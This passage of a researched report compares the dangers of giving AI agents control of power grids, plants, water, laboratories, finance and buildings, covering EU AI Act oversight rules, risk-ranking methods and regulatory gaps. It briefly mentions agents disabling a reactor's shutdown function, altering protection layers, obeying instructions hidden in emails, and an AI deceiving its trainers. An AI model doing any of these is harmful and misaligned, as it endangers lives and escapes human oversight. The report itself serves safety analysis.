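The article does not require a person to approve every action. It requires confirmation only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. For those systems, two people usually have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no equivalent rule for opening a valve or disconnecting a power line, so an agent could do either on its own and still comply, as long as somebody could watch it and intervene effectively.

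Intervening is harder for some systems than for others. The AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, which suits a crane but not a power grid. It also requires that people be able to reverse the system's output, which isn't the same as reversing the physical effects.

The article calls for suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to prevent the bias, and it didn't prevent it among the students in Skitka's flight simulation.

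### When do these rules start to apply?

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for safety components of regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that sells one copy of a plant agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change, since suppliers may want to do that several times a year.

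The amendment also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028.

### Nuclear, grid and financial regulators

Regulators in these sectors have older rules that affect agents, though most of these rules contain little about AI. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States jointly advised developers to consider how autonomous an AI system is and how serious its failure would be. The US regulator's 2023 AI strategy describes four levels, from AI that gives people information to AI that decides without human intervention. The regulator expects higher levels to need closer scrutiny. Neither document is binding. The 30-minute principle of Britain's regulator, ONR, applies whether or not a plant uses AI.

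In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require grid control rooms to staff their main real-time positions with certified operators. This would make it difficult to let an AI agent run a control room alone, though the standards don't limit what an agent may do.

Financial regulators have the most experience with software that acts faster than people can approve. They mostly require automatic limits and a way to stop the software, as the US market access rule does. EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once and to receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in December 2025 about agents that act without human approval but created no new requirement.

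Of the five systems, laboratory automation has the clearest gap in coverage. Neither set of agency guidance deals with it, and the AI Act's infrastructure category doesn't include it. DNA order screening covers some of what a laboratory buys, but not what an agent is allowed to tell the robots to do. Buildings are better covered because their control systems count as operational technology in the December guidance.

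### A proposal with four kinds of oversight

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, propose a more detailed scheme for critical infrastructure. It matches four kinds of oversight to different tasks.

| Oversight | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety constraints in advance | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
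| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

They then assign these kinds of oversight to sectors. Energy gets a mix of on-the-loop and in-the-loop oversight, with people in command during large outages. Water gets on-the-loop oversight for routine inspection and in-the-loop oversight for decisions that affect safety or supply. In healthcare, human approval is the default.

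Sharma and Pursiainen based these assignments on judgement, drawing on earlier research, the AI Act and international standards. They didn't test any of the arrangements or compare their accident rates. The sector assignments also concern robots, such as drones that inspect power lines and machines that crawl through pipes, so they are weak evidence about a software agent that switches power lines off. The paper covers banking only briefly because banks use few robots, and it doesn't assign oversight to payments.

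Some of the suggestions fit past accidents well. Restoring the Spanish grid, for example, was slow enough for people to approve important steps. Protection that must act within milliseconds also has to be automatic, though conventional relays already provide it without AI.

Relying on a person to monitor a system that is running steadily is more doubtful, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. A grid can collapse in seconds, so putting people in command during a crisis works only if they have set the limits beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress impairs human judgement in a crisis, and expect systems to switch between kinds of oversight or combine them.

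### Where the documents agree and differ

All four documents call for people to be able to step in, and for more human control where mistakes are more serious. They differ mainly on whether a person has to approve before the agent acts.

| Document | Binding? | Position on prior approval | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, December 2025 | No | Limit AI control of equipment without it | Known weaknesses of AI |
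| Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026 | No | Required for high-impact actions | Mostly invented scenarios |
| AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not generally required, but people must be able to intervene | Lawmakers' reasoning |
| Sharma and Pursiainen, March 2026 | No | Depends on the task | Earlier research and judgement |

The AI Act is the weakest of the four documents on prior approval, although it is the only one that will be enforceable. Its weakness is partly reasonable, since some responses can't wait for a person to approve them. But none of the four limits how many approval requests one person may have to review, although industry guidance sets such limits for alarms, so a company could follow the May guidance and still send an operator 500 requests a day.

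None of these documents ranks the five systems by danger either. The AI Act only separates high-risk uses from others, so a traffic-light controller and a pressure sensor for drinking water fall into the same category. The May guidance leaves each organisation to classify its own agents' actions, so two organisations with identical equipment could classify the same action differently.

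## How do the systems compare on one scale?

Engineers have several methods for deciding which hazard to deal with first. Nobody designed them for AI agents, but three of them help show what a fair comparison of the five systems needs and where it can go wrong.

### Multiplying scores

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores and address the failures with the highest results first.

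Suppose an engineer scores two mistakes that an agent might make:

- Overfilling a petrol tank: **9 × 2 × 5 = 90**
- Leaving an office too warm: **3 × 6 × 5 = 90**

The results are equal, even though overfilling the tank could kill people and a warm office would only annoy them. Multiplying the scores makes little sense because they only rank failures. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3, but nobody has shown that it is three times as bad.

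Wheeler (2011) calculates in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different results. Under the car industry's criteria, a dangerous fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in a car's fit and finish can both get a result of 360.

Wheeler suggests reading the scores as the digits of a code, with severity first. The petrol tank then gets 925 and the office 365. A reader pointed out under the article that this method also has a drawback, because a failure coded 811 outranks one coded 799, even though the second is almost as severe, far more common and much harder to detect. In 2019, the car industry's handbook replaced the multiplied score with priority levels.

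Likelihood is the hardest of the three scores to assign to an agent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to an AI system that learns to deceive its trainers, and rates the likelihood as "Low but non-zero". That could mean a score of 1 or 3, and choosing 3 instead of 1 would triple the result.

### Counting the layers of protection

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) uses estimated frequencies instead of scores, so multiplying them is legitimate. Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA* explains that the estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten. According to the process-safety company Primatech, the calculation works only if the initial problem and the failures of each layer are independent.

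Suppose an agent's commands push a reactor towards a dangerous pressure once a year. The operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of accidents a year is

**1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000**

That is one accident in 1,000 years. If the agent has also switched off the shutdown function, only the operator is left to prevent an accident, and the rate rises to one in 10 years. The extra access makes an accident 100 times as likely, even though the reactor and the agent's mistake are the same.

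The answer depends just as much on how often the agent makes the mistake, which nobody knows.

AIChE also lists the qualities a layer of protection needs, including independence, reliability, access security and "management of change", which means rechecking the protection when something in the plant changes. A layer that an agent can alter lacks access security. Replacing the language model inside an agent should count as a change, even if the supplier calls it an upgrade.

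Engineers apply the method to one cause and one consequence at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations of commands that are acceptable individually, like those in PLCBench. *More Issues with LOPA From the Originators* warns that the simple arithmetic is valid only when engineers follow the method's strict rules.

### Starting from the worst outcome

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering* to protect infrastructure from sabotage. Engineers begin with the outcomes that must never happen. They then map the systems involved, work out what an attacker would need to cause each outcome, and try to make it physically impossible.

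*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells engineers to assume that the attacker already has access, including every password, and understands the equipment. This assumption suits AI agents well, because a company that connects an agent deliberately gives it access.

The engineers rank outcomes by their consequences and leave out the likelihood of an attack. In INL's example for electricity companies, each outcome gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on each of six weighted criteria.

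| Criterion | Weight | Points for a wrecked steam turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 |
| Number of systems affected | 3 | 3 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 |

The turbine was at a real power station, where a power failure stopped the oil pumps. Repairs and lost income cost $42 million. The weighted points total 38 out of 70, or 54%.

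The weights can give a fatal accident a strangely low score. An accident that killed several workers but scored nothing on the other criteria would get 10 points out of 70, or 14%. Raising the weight for safety to 3, the usual maximum, would increase its score to only 20%, compared with 52% for the turbine. Freeman and colleagues encourage users to choose their own criteria and weights, but a company that cares most about lives would need to change more than the safety weight.

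The method is better at finding what to protect. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, where the analysis narrowed the threat to power stations to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. This is INL's account of its own work, and it doesn't show how many attacks the method has prevented. But a company could use the same approach to decide which few commands an agent should never be able to send.

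### Ten actions compared

Engineers use all three methods to rate particular events rather than whole industries. For an agent, even rating each command may not be specific enough, because opening a tank's inlet valve is safe when the tank is half full but dangerous when it is 96% full.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 15 pairs of cases like this. Each pair had the same command but two equipment states, one safe and one unsafe. Without the state, the two cases looked identical, so no model could reliably tell them apart. With it, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none. The test was small, and larger models might do better, but they would still need the state to tell the cases apart.

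The table therefore gives the circumstances of an action where they matter. It lists one mild and one severe action from each system. **M** marks a value that was measured or is set by a payment rule, **A** marks one that comes from real accidents or thefts, and **J** marks a judgement, including estimates from made-up examples.

| Action | Reversibility | Time to harm | Monitorability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
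| Plant, mild: changing an air-handling setpoint within limits | Recovers in hours (M) | Hours, if ever (J) | Good with a separate log (M) | One room (M) |
| Plant, severe: overfilling a vessel with flammable liquid | Deaths are permanent (A) | About 2.5 hours or more (A) | Poor if the gauge fails (A) | One site and its neighbours (A) |
| Water, mild: stopping the pumps that fill a water tower | Recovers in hours (J) | About 12 hours (J) | Good (J) | One town (J) |
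| Power, severe: disconnecting a major line on a strained grid | Power returns in hours or days, but deaths are permanent (A) | Seconds or minutes (A) | Poor, or too late to help (A) | Tens of millions of people (A) |
| Laboratory, mild: dispensing the wrong volume in a harmless test | Repeat the test, but the materials are lost (M) | Seconds (J) | Found only after the run (M) | One plate (M) |
| Laboratory, severe: sending out an infectious sample by mistake | Possibly none (J) | Days or weeks (J) | Poor (J) | Potentially worldwide (J) |
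| Finance, mild: paying a fake shop by credit card | Usually refundable (M) | About 120 days (M) | Good, on the statement (J) | One account (J) |
| Finance, severe: sending an exchange's cryptocurrency to a thief | Partly recoverable (A) | Minutes (A) | Exact, but too late (A) | One exchange's customers (A) |
| Building, mild: turning off an office's cooling | Recovers in hours (J) | Hours, if ever (J) | Good, because people complain (J) | One floor (J) |
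| Building, severe: running a smoke-control fan backwards in a fire | Deaths are permanent (J) | Minutes (J) | Poor (J) | One building (J) |

Half of the 40 entries are judgements. Only eight are measurements, and all eight describe mild actions, because severe ones, such as blacking out a country, can't be tested experimentally. Published ratings of agent failures have similar problems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and how easily someone could detect the problem in time, but it labels the ratings as illustrative rather than validated.

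The power grid's entry for deaths matters for the ranking because blackouts cause harm that restoring power can't reverse. People die when medical equipment, cooling or transport fails. Anderson and Bell estimated in *Lights Out* (2012) that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

### Three ways to rank them

One way to avoid multiplying unlike quantities is to rank the actions by the most important property alone. The next table ranks them by each of three properties separately, with 1 as the most dangerous and an equals sign for a tie.

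| Action | Least reversible first | Fastest harm first | Widest reach first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out an infectious sample | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Disconnecting a major power line | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Running a smoke-control fan backwards | 2= | 3= | 6 |
| Overfilling a vessel | 2= | 5 | 5 |
| Sending cryptocurrency to a thief | 5 | 3= | 3 |
| Dispensing the wrong volume | 6 | 1 | 8= |
| Paying a fake shop by card | 7 | 10 | 8= |
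| Stopping the water pumps | 8= | 8 | 4 |
| Turning off an office's cooling | 8= | 6= | 7 |
| Changing an air-handling setpoint | 8= | 6= | 8= |

Disconnecting a major power line comes second in all three rankings. Overfilling a vessel and sending away an exchange's cryptocurrency are always in the top half. The card payment, the office cooling and the air-handling setpoint are always in the bottom half.

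The infectious sample's rank varies the most across the criteria. It comes first for irreversibility and reach but ninth for speed, because an infection takes time to spread. That delay helps only if somebody knows the sample is gone, just as the hours before a vessel overflows help only if its gauge works. Ranking by speed alone therefore makes both actions look safer than they are.

Ranking by speed puts a wasted laboratory plate above a blackout, because the liquid is lost within seconds. Ranking by reach puts a town's interrupted water supply above an explosion that kills people. A company should set aside trivial harms before ranking by either property. Among the five severe actions, the one involving the power line would then rank first for speed.

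Some rankings depend on the example chosen. The plant would rank near the top for speed if the example were a turbine that loses its load instead of the overfilled vessel. If blackouts killed nobody, the power line would fall from joint second to fifth for irreversibility, behind the cryptocurrency.

### Does access matter more than the sector?

Sector predicts little in these rankings. In the irreversibility ranking, every system has one action in the top half and one in the bottom half. An agent that can read everything in a refinery but change nothing is less dangerous than one that can run the smoke fans in an office. Townsend's account of the Booz Allen tests also shows that an agent doesn't need much experience of a sector to affect its equipment.

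Partnership on AI also decides how closely to monitor an agent without ranking the sectors. It considers the stakes, how reversible the agent's actions are, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. But it counts work in a regulated, high-risk field as a sign of high stakes, so the sector still has some influence.

A company can reduce the danger without changing what the equipment does. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a laboratory machine for coating mirrors. The interlocks that stop a human operator also stop the agent, and the agent can't alter or choose the measurements that determine whether its work succeeded. Nobody has tested these protections against deliberate attempts to break them. Vyas and colleagues go further and say that in industrial plants, the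 language model should never have the authority to carry out actions.

The danger depends on what a setting controls as well as on the agent's level of access. With the same permission to change temperature settings within limits, an agent could make an office stuffy, freeze a store of vaccines or bring a reactor closer to an explosion. The claim is right that "energy" or "finance" is too broad a label, but a company also needs to know which function the agent can reach and what state the equipment is in.

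Even read-only access isn't equally safe in every sector, since a laboratory's data may themselves be dangerous.

### Which system comes first?

**Power grids** have the strongest case for ranking first if speed and reach matter most. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as "escalation hubs" because other infrastructure depends on them and fails when they do. The main argument against ranking grids first is that agents there mostly run studies, and few can switch equipment on or off. Protective relays also usually prevent equipment damage.

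People who care most about irreversibility would rank **laboratories** as the most dangerous. An infectious disease can keep spreading after people discover the mistake, whereas a fire eventually runs out of fuel. But all four entries for the infectious sample are judgements, and trained staff still handle much of the material in automated laboratories. The disagreement is largely about how to treat very unlikely disasters. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people has the same expected toll as one that kills one person every year. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is a thousand times smaller, and nobody currently knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

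**Finance** comes first because agents already have access to it. If 10 million shopping agents each wasted $50 a year, the total would be $500 million, more than Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes. But for each person the loss would be an annoyance, and much of it might be refundable. Finance is more dangerous where an agent can make large, irreversible transfers, though even then somebody may be able to replace the money.

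The argument for ranking **industrial plants** highest is that a mistake there can kill people directly. A blackout kills mainly by disabling things such as ventilators and traffic lights. A backup generator can prevent some of those deaths, but no similar backup protects someone standing next to a vessel when it explodes. However, hazardous plants usually have independent shutdown systems and relief valves, while a bank account or a grid control room may have no comparable safeguards.

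Ordinary heating and cooling in **buildings** is not the most dangerous system to connect, but the smoke fan ties with the vessel and the power line for irreversibility. The belief that buildings are safe is therefore a poor reason to give an agent control of everything in one.

Switching equipment on a power grid is arguably the most dangerous of these systems to connect to an agent. It ranks near the top whichever property is given priority, and evidence from real blackouts supports all four of its entries. Financial agents could easily do more harm than grid agents next year, though, because far more agents have access to money.

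### What nobody has counted

To compare the expected harm, engineers would need to know how often agents make each kind of mistake. US agencies have assessed the risks of AI to 16 infrastructure sectors and one subsector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the government's auditors, found that none of the 17 assessments measured both how bad an event would be and how likely it was. The agencies had only 90 days, and their instructions didn't fully cover the task. In February 2026, the recommendation to fix those instructions was still open, with completion expected in March 2027.

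Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but a count can't be used to compare systems without the number of tasks the agents carried out. The 188 cases would be about one in 5,000 tasks if the agents had carried out a million, and about one in 5 million if they had carried out a billion. The list also covers company software rather than valves and power lines, and Cyera is a security company that sells products for controlling agents.

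Older accidents are a better guide to consequences than to likelihood. Petrol vapour explodes the same way whether a person or an agent left the valve open, so Buncefield is still good evidence about what an overfilled tank can do. But the accident doesn't show how often an agent would leave the valve open.

Agents may also fail for reasons that rarely appear in the old records, such as obeying an instruction hidden in an email or mistaking a real plant for a simulation. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares agents that look after computer systems to automatic control systems, and argues that agents are the most complex software ever built. When older automation failed in surprising ways, engineers could usually read its rules and find the one that caused the failure.

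An agent can also change far more settings in a shift than a person can. If agents at 100 plants run on the same model, they could all make the same mistake on the same day.

New records will take a long time to build up. If a type of agent runs for a number of years without a serious accident, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible accident rate at about 3 divided by that number. Showing that an agent causes fewer than one serious accident in 1,000 years would therefore take about

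**3 ÷ (1/1,000) = 3,000 years of accident-free operation**

A supplier with identical agents at 300 plants could collect that in 10 years if accidents at the plants were independent and the supplier never changed the model. Near misses would provide evidence sooner. Plants could count the commands blocked by their fixed limits and the number of times their shutdown systems activate, and publish both counts with the total commands and hours of operation.
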